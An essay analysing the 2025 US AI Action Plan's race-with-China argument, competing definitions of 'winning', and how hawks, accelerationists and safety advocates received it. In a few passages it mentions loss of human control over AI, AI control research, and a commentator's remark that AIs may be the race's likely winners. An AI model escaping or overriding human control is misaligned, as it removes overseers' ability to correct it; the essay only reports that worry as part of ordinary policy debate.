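# The race with China in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

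## The plan and its argument from a race

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term. The plan recommends artificial intelligence (AI) policies to US federal agencies, on subjects ranging from building permits for data centres to the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction ends by promising a "roadmap to victory". Most readers have taken the rival to be China.

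### A list of jobs for federal agencies

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation asked the public for ideas. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded, according to a summary that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in the week of the plan's launch.

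CSET found many of the respondents' proposals in the finished plan, including faster permits, support for freely available models, and research into how AI systems work internally. The plan also contains measures against the "patchwork" of state rules that several big companies had complained about. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a statement that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. The White House reprinted the statement in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan contains nothing about immigration, which a significant number of respondents, including Google, had stressed as a source of AI talent.

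Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the science office; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who signed in his other role as national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the main staff drafter.

None of the plan is law. CSET stressed that the plan's proposals are only proposals and are limited to the tools federal agencies already have. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the plan is "not self-executing", meaning that an agency must act before anything changes for a company or a citizen. Michael Horowitz, one of seven experts in Brandt, Duffy and colleagues' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that many of the actions might come to nothing because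 the White House had specified no funding for them.

The plan itself does not bind agencies, but Trump gave parts of it legal force by signing three executive orders on the day of its release. One speeds up federal permits for data centres, and another sets up a programme for exporting American AI. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to avoid buying AI models with what the administration regards as an ideological slant.

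The plan groups its recommendations under three "pillars". "Accelerate AI Innovation" is by far the longest, with 58 actions under 15 headings. They cover repealing rules, retraining workers, and using AI in science, government offices and the armed forces. This pillar also has a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has 29 actions on permits, the power grid, chip factories, electricians and cybersecurity.

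"Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has only 16 policy actions. The first concerns "full-stack" export packages, in which American firms sell chips, data centres, models, software and standards abroad together. Others concern export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending a technology to named countries or buyers. The rest include actions on biosecurity and on testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

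Together that makes 103 bulleted actions. At the launch, the White House counted "over 90 federal policy actions", a figure that the law firm Katten (2025) passed on to its clients and most press reports repeated. The likely explanation is that the White House rounded down or merged overlapping items. One bullet, on testing AI models for national-security risks, appears word for word on both page 22 and page 23. Three bullets in separate chapters concern the same forthcoming national research strategy.

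*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also counts 103 recommendations. It checked the public record for each one and, as of 27 August 2026, rated 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented and 9 as in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Agencies had therefore produced something visible for 61 of the 103, or 59 per cent, a good rate for a document with no legal force.

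In this count, "completed" means only that the agency has issued the administrative product the recommendation asked for. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, task forces, calls for bids and programme announcements. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could finish the job by issuing a document, and weaker where the job needed construction, money from Congress or a foreign government's consent. On infrastructure, it found covered projects and selected sites, but no completed data centres or delivered megawatts that it could credit to the plan. The 33 unverified items are not necessarily failures, since some of that work may be secret. The count measures official activity, not whether the United States has moved forward in any race.

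### The argument, step by step

A race argument, in its general form, justifies a policy by the need for the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in AI, above all China. The White House packs its own version into the first three sentences of the introduction. Laid out in order, the steps are these:

1. The United States is in a race with others for global dominance in AI.
2. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards.
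3. Setting the standards brings broad economic and military benefits.
4. So the United States, with its allies, must have the largest ecosystem.

The plan defines neither "ecosystem" nor "standards." "Ecosystem" seems to include everything from chips and power supply to models, applications and the firms and people who use them. The plan uses "standards" in two senses, and a country can do well at setting one kind and badly at the other. On page 20 the word mostly refers to formal specifications and rules that governments and companies negotiate in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. On page 4 the plan uses it more loosely, saying that open-weight models "could become global standards" if enough businesses and researchers build on them.

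The list also makes the link between steps 2 and 3 look firmer than it is. In the original sentence, the owner of the largest ecosystem will set standards "and" reap benefits, so the benefits might come from the ecosystem's size, with standards as a side effect. The best support for the stricter reading, that the benefits come from setting the standards, is on page 4, where the White House says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

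The conclusion depends on two more premises, neither of which is in the introduction. One is that the winner's advantage lasts. If finishing second only delays a country by six months, it has much less reason to make sacrifices to finish first. The Wilson Center added this premise when it paraphrased the argument, writing that the leading country would capture the benefits "for decades to come".

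The other missing premise is that each policy defended by appeal to the race would actually move the United States forward relative to its rivals. Trump skipped this step in his launch speech, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, when he said that AI companies cannot pay for every article and book their models learn from because "China's not doing it." That may be true, but the remark gives no estimate of how much the payments would slow American firms or what writers would lose without them. The plan makes no recommendation on copyright, so Trump was already using the race to defend a policy outside it.

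Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the fullest case against the premise of a lasting prize in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Their main point is that knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved to competitors that the approach worked and showed them what to aim for. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. On their account, a leader that speeds up can make its followers speed up too.

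They also doubt that selling first brings the same advantage in AI as it did in social networks. A social network gets more useful to each member as others join, but AI users can switch models when a cheaper or better one comes out, and the leading companies change places in the rankings every month or so.

Arbel and Tokson take up the obvious counterexamples. The West has kept its lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and workers' unwritten know-how, none of which a rival can copy from a paper. Arbel and Tokson treat recursive self-improvement as the best case for a durable lead in models, since an AI system good enough to improve itself might compound a small advantage into a very large one. They answer that the gains would have to be exponential, that diminishing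 returns are normal in technology, and that hardware and electricity would remain bottlenecks. This is their weakest reply, because a lead only has to last long enough for its owner to do something irreversible with it. Whether compounding gains would allow that is an open empirical question.

The White House accepts the point about leaks. Page 22 of the plan justifies testing American frontier models on the grounds that the dangers in them are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If adversaries will soon have the same capabilities, a lead in models alone won't last long, and the lasting benefits have to come from something that spreads less easily, such as chip factories, power stations, or a few billion people who are used to American software. That may be why the second step is about ecosystems. It makes the argument stronger than its critics sometimes allow,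 since Arbel and Tokson accept that an industrial lead of this sort is worth having. But they reject the idea that such a lead should exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that cars, medicines and power plants go through.

### The space race as a model

The plan's only historical comparison is in the third sentence of its introduction: "Just like we won the space race", the United States and its allies must win this one. Trump made the same comparison at the launch, calling the competition a test "unlike anything since the dawn of the space age".

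Thirteen days after the plan was published, one of its signatories pointed out an obvious difficulty with comparing the AI race to the space race. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told ministers from Asian and Pacific countries in Incheon, South Korea, that the two races were very alike, but that the AI race "has no finish line". He meant this as encouragement, and went on to offer them American technology that was ready for sale that day, but the space race was winnable because it had a finish line. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former US diplomat who later worked on high-risk AI at Microsoft, describes orbit and the Moon landing as milestones that gave the public a sense of closure, while AI development goes on with no point at which anyone can declare a winner.

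The space race was not clear-cut either. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) noted that the Soviet Union put the first human in space and the United States put the first on the Moon, after which both gave up on sending people any further for decades. The United States won partly because it was ahead when both countries lost interest.

Industry leaders say the finish line for AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches human ability in every area, or the "superintelligence" that might follow it. Scott and Axios object that experts don't agree on how to define this goal. The plan's signatories adopted the idea of a race from people who expect AGI, but the plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so the question of definition hardly arises.

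A country can stop racing once it reaches a finish line. If Congress had suspended a safety rule in 1965 to get to the Moon, people could have asked for it back in 1969. If the race has no end, a rule that is too burdensome this year because of the race will be too burdensome every year after. Nobody can say who is winning an endless race, either, until someone chooses a measure.

### What counts as winning

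The plan contains at least three such measures. Two are in the opening sentence of the first pillar: America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it must also lead the world in applying them. The first could be tested by comparing frontier models. Two pages later, the White House treats the second as more urgent. It says the bottleneck today is "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. It gives healthcare as an example. The plan would also have the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools.

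The third measure is the world market. The plan says American AI should become the "gold standard" worldwide, with allies building on it. On page 20, it adds the aim of spreading American systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world".

The same country may not come first on all three. A country could have the best models but few customers abroad, or sell widely abroad while its own hospitals are slow to adopt AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre worry about the first case. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but a much more precarious position elsewhere. In poorer countries, they write, China offers subsidised systems that are "good enough".

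In public, the president's advisers mostly defined winning by market share. A week before the launch, Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won if American companies held, say, 80 per cent of the market in five years, and that if the Chinese firm Huawei held 80 per cent, "we did something very, very wrong", as the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reported. Reports differ on what the 80 per cent measures. The trade publication MeriTalk reported Sacks applying it to "global compute", the world's stock of AI computing power, while Kahl and Mitre quote him applying it to the share of the world that uses American technology. A country could own most of the world's computing power while only a minority of the world's users use its technology. CIO Dive also reported Sacks saying that an 80 per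 cent share for Huawei would mean defeat, and naming three elements of winning, which were to out-innovate the competition, build the most infrastructure and develop the biggest ecosystem.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, was blunter at an event in September 2025, where he said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested counting tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, to see whose technology the world uses for AI. Axios noted that nobody has a good way to do this for Chinese systems, so officials cannot yet measure victory this way. Kratsios told the ministers in Incheon that the real revolution lay in what people would do with frontier systems rather than in the systems themselves, which sounds closer to adoption as the goal.

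These differences matter because different meanings of winning call for different policies, most clearly on chips. If winning means having the strongest models, the United States should keep its best chips from Chinese laboratories. If it means market share, the country has reason to sell them there, since each sale is one that Huawei did not make. Krishnan defended exports on roughly those grounds, arguing that they slow Huawei down by depriving it of revenue. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued earlier that afternoon that selling the chips is self-defeating even for a country that wants market share, because they can help improve Chinese models. So people who agree on a measure can still disagree about exports, depending on whether they count this year's sales or those five years from now. The legal and policy journal Just Security found little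 guidance in the plan on how to weigh one against the other.

Open-weight models raise a similar conflict. A model that anyone can download spreads American technology quickly, but it also gives rivals a finished model to build on. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta.

Even the demand for fewer rules looks different depending on what the race means. On page 3, the plan says global leadership requires a private sector free of "bureaucratic red tape". On page 5, it attributes slow adoption partly to a complicated regulatory landscape, which supports that demand, but also to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that hesitates to buy a diagnostic system because nobody has settled what counts as safe would adopt it sooner with more rules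 of the right kind. The White House partly accepts this, since it wants national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and farming.

Kahl and Mitre go further and split the contest into five races, each with its own programme. They would use export controls and better security at American laboratories to compete on innovation, and a closer partnership between government and the AI companies to speed up military adoption. They would spend on factory automation and retraining to get AI into the economy, and finance infrastructure in developing countries to compete abroad. The fifth race is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides should want to avoid, so they recommend limited cooperation with Beijing. A government that followed all five programmes would be trying to beat China in AI while working with it on AI safety.

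### Where the plan names China

The plan's introduction uses the word "race" six times, counting the space race, but never names China. It refers instead to "competitors" and "malicious actors". A quotation from Trump at the front of the document mentions "global competitors", also without naming any.

China appears in three places in the plan. On page 4, CAISI is to test frontier models "from the People's Republic of China" for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. On page 14, the White House writes that American power capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. On page 20, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it objects to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

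Everywhere else the opponents are "adversaries", "rivals" or "countries of concern", even in the chapters on chip export controls, which bear most directly on China. The plan also rarely mentions the race after the introduction. The word reappears on page 8, where other countries "have raced ahead" in collecting scientific data, and on page 16, where a stronger grid will help in "winning the AI race". Many of the recommendations have no obvious connection with a rival, such as guidance on deepfakes as courtroom evidence or a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land.

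The speeches were less reserved. Trump named China at least eleven times at the launch, according to Rev's transcript. Only four of those mentions concern AI, and three more concern electricity and coal. The rest are about trade, factories and diplomacy, some of them friendly. Trump said "We're getting along very well with China" and spoke of his respect for President Xi Jinping. He also said the United States was ahead of China in AI "very substantially". He was still describing it as far ahead in March 2026, according to the National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. A large and secure lead would be a reason to slow down and take care, so anyone who wants speed also has to argue that the lead could vanish. Trump did so by saying that the greatest threat of all would be to forfeit the race and push partners towards rival technology. Vice President JD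 Vance warned more starkly, in a remark that Arbel and Tokson quote, that pausing AI development for the sake of safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Reporters and analysts then added China to their accounts of the plan. Agence France-Presse, in ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025), described a strategy to help big technology companies in their "race to stay ahead of China". Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) ended that headline with "against China". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Ford (2025) summarised the policy as American supremacy "in the race with China". Trump had said that no foreign nation would beat the United States, and Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* (2025)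 added China to that sentence. Even Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, added "with China" after the closing quotation mark when he quoted the plan's opening line in Brandt and colleagues (he also changed "The United States" to "America").

The addition is a fair reading of what the White House had in mind. The plan names no other rival country, and Sacks had spent the previous week talking about Huawei. But the wording commits the government to less than the headlines suggested. A ban on advanced chips for "adversaries" lets officials decide, sale by sale, whether a Chinese buyer counts as one. The wording may also have been convenient, since Trump told the launch audience that his administration was still completing a trade deal with China.

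## How hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates read the plan in 2025

The plan drew less criticism than Dean Ball, its main staff drafter, had expected. He thought critics would attack it for giving too much weight to risk, for giving it too little, and for focusing on the wrong risks. Instead, it "was well received, which was not part of my model of the world", he said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left the White House in August 2025. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had not voted for Trump, thought it might be the administration's best-received policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he mentioned that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had also endorsed it.

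People with different goals praised the plan. Hawks judge AI policy first by whether it strengthens the United States and weakens China's military and technological power. Accelerationists want companies to build AI, and everyone else to adopt it, as fast as possible and with few legal limits. Safety advocates want public rules or safeguards against serious harm from AI, including misuse and loss of human control. These labels are rough, and a fair number of people fit two of them.

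### Hawks

The most detailed hawkish reading came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and foreign policy think tank. On launch day, nine of its researchers annotated long extracts from the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), mostly with approval. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the centre's technology programme, called the export packages overdue, because Huawei had often beaten Western firms to 4G and 5G contracts by bundling equipment with financing and support. Caleb Withers recalled that nobody had been sure CAISI would survive the change of administration, and hoped the plan would help it attract talent. Janet Egan welcomed federal help for AI companies in protecting their models. She wrote that foreign states have more reason to steal from American firms as those firms get further ahead, and that security rules may eventually have to be mandatory.

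Chilukuri also liked the proposal to compare how different countries' security services adopt AI, which few other reviewers noticed. He says the intelligence agencies study other countries and the Commerce Department studies the United States, but hardly anyone combines their findings. As a result, the government can't say whether it is ahead or behind.

The CNAS researchers' complaints were mostly about allies. Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing a bid for "dominance" and asking other countries to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies. Geoffrey Gertz thought the administration's trade policy had left partners wondering whether they could trust the United States at all. Emily Kilcrease wanted fewer threats and more inducements, such as faster export licences for countries that cooperate. She also pointed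 out that tariffs could slow data centre construction, which the White House was trying to speed up with easier permits.

In Congress, the leading hawks sat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In June its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, described AI as central to a new Cold War with China, The Washington Times (2025) reported. On 22 July, the day before the plan's launch, he criticised the administration's decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China at two events, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The committee's newsletter of 19 July, *ICYMI* (2025), listed his warning on chips first among its efforts to "Win the Competition with China".

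The plan does not mention the H20. It calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls, which Moolenaar wanted, so he had little reason to criticize the text but good reason to criticize the government that published it. Hawks were still making this distinction in January 2026, when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), in testimony to Congress, credited Trump with wanting to win but criticized what his administration was doing.

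For these hawks, winning means holding more power than China. LatestLY's *US Lawmaker Warns Against H20 Chip Sales to China* reported a speech in which Moolenaar described AI, chips and quantum computing as "the backbone of national security, diplomacy, and global power". On that view, the core of the plan is its third pillar and the measures against theft. The CNAS researchers said much less about deregulation. Their only comment on the red tape section is Chilukuri's forecast that the threat to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws would grow as AI spread through government programmes. He did not say whether that would be good or bad.

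Hawks disagreed over how much to restrict. Moolenaar's committee and the CNAS researchers both wanted to keep advanced chips away from China. But several of the researchers were also keen to sell American technology to everybody else, and Ruby Scanlon warned that blunt new controls on chipmaking machine parts could cost American and allied firms the revenue that pays for their research.

A few people in the security world doubted the race itself. Trey Herr, an Atlantic Council expert in Brookie, Herr and colleagues, complained that the White House had never explained what the country was racing towards. He compared AI to the battleship race before the First World War, when Britain and Germany built ever bigger ships on the theory that one decisive battle would settle their economic survival. Shipbuilders encouraged them, and the contest had less and less to do with security. Herr also noted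 that the State Department had just closed the office responsible for countering China in standards bodies, which the plan presents as a priority. The newsletter ChinaTalk had similar doubts about whether the plan would be carried out. Its *Trump's AI Action Plan* grades the plan "would be real nice if it happens", one step above "too good to be true".

### Accelerationists

The day after the launch, the White House published a collection of accelerationists' reactions to the plan. Officials chose the quotations, so they don't show how opinion was divided, but they are a good guide to what each supporter hoped to gain. Joel Kaplan of Meta said the plan would help the company "keep our foot on the gas" in a fierce competition with China. Ravi Mhatre, founder of the venture capital firm Lightspeed, wrote that in AI "you either own the frontier or get commoditized", and praised the plan for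 streamlining regulation and bringing more energy online. Teresa Carlson, who runs the policy institute of the venture firm General Catalyst, was pleased that the White House had put growth ahead of "bureaucratic barriers". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that America's unique advantage was President Trump, and did not comment on any of the plan's provisions.

Free-market groups explained more of their reasoning. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, published *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* on launch day. It saw the call for a "try-first" culture in American industry as central to the plan. R Street connects this with "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new things without first asking a regulator, and credits that principle with the worldwide success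 of American internet companies. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, making the same point: "We've got to let the private sector cook."

R Street concluded that beating China was the administration's top priority and that the freedom to innovate and invest was the way to do it. It sees the stakes as partly commercial and partly about whose "policies and values will shape global norms". But it also values permissionless innovation for giving consumers more choice and protecting free speech, neither of which depends on China, so it would presumably want lighter rules even if the US had no rival. For groups like this, the race is a second reason for a policy they already favoured, and a more persuasive one to politicians who don't share their views on regulation.

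R Street's list of notable recommendations covers AI adoption, open models, training, cybersecurity, energy permits, government use of AI and public investment. It leaves out testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, screening DNA orders and controlling chip exports. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, praised the approach of asking where the government can help and otherwise getting "out of the way". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, endorsed the plan as a step towards removing regulatory barriers and speeding up innovation.

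One of two disagreements among accelerationists in July was over political bias in AI. The plan demanded that models sold to the government be free of ideological slant, which R Street regarded as unnecessary regulation in an otherwise light-touch document. Sacks was proud of the policy, and said that when asked how to define "woke", he had recommended calling the conservative activist Christopher Rufo.

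The plan has no legal force, and R Street warned that a future administration could easily undo it. R Street wanted Congress to legislate for preemption, so that federal law would override state law. More than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending around the country at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-minded right, called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), but said it was only the beginning.

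*Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a free-market article published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), praises the plan's focus on competitiveness and near-term innovation and expects existing law to deal with most harms to consumers, a position close to R Street's. But it also criticises the plan, as a safety group might, for not addressing AGI and superintelligence, which it says could leave the country exposed to machines that "outthink their creators".

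### Safety advocates

Safety advocates had expected a much worse plan. Trump's order commissioning it had made American dominance the goal, and Vice President Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris in February. Expectations were "rock bottom", according to *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* in Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, so it "came as a shock" that the plan was fine.

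Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the plan was "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said he was "pretty happy" with much of it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, told Transformer that parts of the plan were "a step in the right direction". A Lawfare contributor heard similar views at AI-related happy hours on Capitol Hill in the days after the launch.

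They all liked roughly the same parts of the plan. The White House called for research into ways of controlling AI systems and into interpretability, the study of why a model produces its outputs. It kept CAISI and gave it more to do, and it backed chip controls and the screening of DNA orders. It also did not propose a full moratorium on state AI laws, an idea the Senate had recently rejected.

Anthropic belongs in this group and in at least one other, since it sells frontier models and supports strict limits on chip sales to China. In its statement, it praised faster construction of data centres and safety testing. It ended by asking for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls.

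The most detailed favourable review was Zvi Mowshowitz's *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and takes seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone, judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". He feared that officials might go too far in policing political bias and in punishing states for their AI laws, but he more often complained that the proposals were too weak. For example, he asked how the government would make sure it tested frontier models before their release, and what it would do if it found something.

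Mowshowitz did not accept the White House's version of the race argument, and remarked in passing that the most likely winners of the AI race were the AIs. He still approved of the plan because he judged it against what this administration might otherwise have published, and he found it hard to imagine a much better plan getting through "given who was doing the approving".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, rejected that relative standard. In a long comment on the review's LessWrong copy, he called the plan "close to the worst piece of policy work" he had seen. He compared himself to a researcher who had spent his career trying to prevent nuclear war, then watched his colleagues applaud a government plan to triple the arsenal because it also set aside a little money for iodine tablets. He thought winning the race would not bring the "golden age" the White House promised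 and had a substantial chance of killing everyone.

Habryka then rated each of the plan's 30 policy headings, and judged 14 of them bad or worse. He criticized the revival of American chip manufacturing most strongly. A handful of factories now make all the most advanced chips, and Habryka regards this bottleneck as the best hope for any future agreement to slow down AI, because governments could control AI by controlling the factories. Scanlon, at CNAS, also saw leverage in the near-monopolies that the United States and its allies hold in chipmaking, but she wanted to use it to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. Habryka was more positive about the sections on incident response and AI control, and thought the use of AI in government could be the best thing in the plan if it led to better decisions.

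Mowshowitz and Habryka disagreed mainly about which part of the plan matters. Mowshowitz thought it was the proposed actions, and that readers should ignore the talk of racing. Habryka replied that a plan with no legal force is almost all talk. He said agencies would have to interpret its vague recommendations and would follow the spirit of the introduction, dropping whatever conflicted with the race and adding whatever suited it.

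Ball's account of the aftermath gives Habryka some support. Ball told Statecraft that agencies were already citing the plan to justify things it had not directly called for, as he had hoped they would. But an agency can cite the section on interpretability as easily as the opening line about dominance, so the mechanism Habryka describes could also help safety. Mowshowitz later conceded that he should have put more stress on how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall course, but he did not change his mind about the proposals.

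Even the safety advocates who welcomed the plan thought it left out the main danger. Kleinman called it a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. Harlan Stewart, whose reaction Mowshowitz summarised, contrasted the plan with the Manhattan Project and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. He felt that governments produce efforts like those when they take a threat seriously.

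Other critics cared more about protecting ordinary people from AI companies than about runaway superintelligence. Congressional Democrats said the plan would create a "wild west" for the industry, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, joined labour, consumer and environmental organisations in a rival "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that technology and oil lobbyists should not be writing the rules.

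Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains several narrower versions of this complaint. Ivan Lopez objected to a "try-first" culture in hospitals, citing a review in which only 5 per cent of studies of language models in medicine had used data from real patient care. Raj Korpan noted that the White House was assigning large research tasks to the National Science Foundation after cancelling more than 1,600 of its grants.

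Safety advocates had no shared idea of winning. For Anthropic, winning meant that American companies developed powerful AI first and did so safely. Mowshowitz also wanted a strong American position, but thought it would be worthless if nobody could control the systems. Habryka wanted the US government to make preventing the race its top diplomatic priority. The Democrats and AI Now were mostly concerned with a different question, which was who bears the consequences when the technology goes wrong.

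### The drafter's account

Ball is hard to place in any one of these groups. He became known as a critic of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, though he softened his criticism as legislators amended it. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He said on Lawfare's podcast that leading the drafting of the plan was a large part of the job from the start.

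In Washington terms, Ball "held the pen". When two agencies want opposite changes to a document, the person with the pen decides between them, which gives a junior official more power than his title suggests. Ball told Statecraft that the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April. He could work that fast because he had done most of the research before he joined the government. He spent the next two and a half months refining the wording and visiting agencies to persuade their leaders.

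Ball sent each agency only the sections of the plan that concerned it, whereas the White House would normally have circulated the whole draft to every department with a stake in it. Each section had a paragraph of strategy followed by a list of actions, and an agency that appeared in only one action still saw the whole section. The Commerce Department, which the plan mentions very often, saw nearly everything. Ball counted 20 to 40 of these small consultations running in parallel. Offices inside the White House read the complete text about a month before publication. The agencies got it only at the last minute, and even then each had to approve only its own part. Ball also had AI models role-play the agencies so that he could prepare for their objections.

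He said he worked this way because a full draft might have leaked and because, if every official could comment on every page, "a lot of cool ideas might have gotten squashed".

The opinions Ball described to Labenz draw on all three groups. Like the accelerationists, he thinks that countries win when people adopt their products, and that writing standards and urging them on others is "not the path to victory". He sounds like a hawk when he says earlier officials were complacent about how quickly Chinese chipmakers would catch up. Like the safety advocates, he is uneasy about how poorly anyone understands AI, which he expects to be transformative by about 2030. He noticed that one of OpenAI's models could identify him as someone who had worked on AI policy in the White House. He did not know how that affected its answers, and thought an army would want to know before relying on such a system.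 After leaving the White House, he returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, and in 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, as Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported.

### How one text pleased so many people

Mowshowitz offers three explanations for the plan's reception. The first is that worried people look at what a government does while the unworried care more about the mood, and this plan combined responsible actions with a defiant mood. The second is that almost everyone agrees on the next few steps, such as more electricity, more adoption and more government expertise, even if they disagree about where those steps lead. The third is that the plan was competent.

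The first explanation is a little unfair to R Street, which did read the proposals and disliked one of them. The second seems the strongest, and Ball's method helps to explain how the plan kept to that common ground. He said he wanted ideas that would get "different people rowing in the same direction", and described the result to Labenz as "positive sum". Because he consulted the agencies section by section, few of them had to consider how one section might conflict with another. Readers could also take the plan section by section and pick out the parts that suited them. In the White House's collection, the National Mining Association took the plan as a clear acknowledgement that coal power is essential to American leadership in AI, and the National Association of Realtors hoped that officials would apply the plan's ideas on permits to housing.

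The plan also leaves out several of the subjects most likely to cause disputes, including copyright, immigration, AGI and whether Nvidia should sell the H20 to China. Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee, writing for Brookings, thought the White House had probably avoided copyright for fear of the political fallout. Ball wanted a section on farming but dropped it because he had too few ideas he believed in, not for tactical reasons.

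It was also easy to judge the plan generously in July 2025, when no agency had yet spent or withheld money, or refused anyone a licence, because of it.

### Concessions, or part of the race?

It is harder to explain why an administration so hostile to AI regulation included the security provisions at all. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought they were concessions. The commenter argued that accelerationists had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on relationships with the people now in charge, while safety advocates had spent theirs on Biden and on research. Because safety advocates had almost no political capital, the commenter thought it was "fantastic" that they got anything.

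This view has some merit. In its submission, Anthropic had asked for many of the measures, and the surprise among safety advocates suggests that they had not thought they could bargain.

But the White House justifies most of these provisions as ways to help win the race. In the section on interpretability, it writes that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and wherever else "lives are at stake", and that breakthroughs would let the United States get more out of AI in national security. It wants to test American frontier models because they show what adversaries will soon have. A hawk who had never worried about runaway AI could accept both arguments, and Withers at CNAS did. He welcomed the interpretability section because it would make the security services demand more reliable systems from companies.

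Hawks had also asked for some of this. In May 2025, when it was unclear whether the AI Safety Institute would survive, Moolenaar and the senior Democrat on his committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the commerce secretary asking him to expand it. They cited a "strong national security need" to understand and prepare for China's progress in AI, as quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). Safety advocates later counted CAISI's survival as good news, but it was at least as much a victory for the China committee.

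Egan argued that even the plan for dealing with AI accidents helps protect American leadership, because a large AI incident could destroy public trust and that leadership with it. Egan compared AI to nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress.

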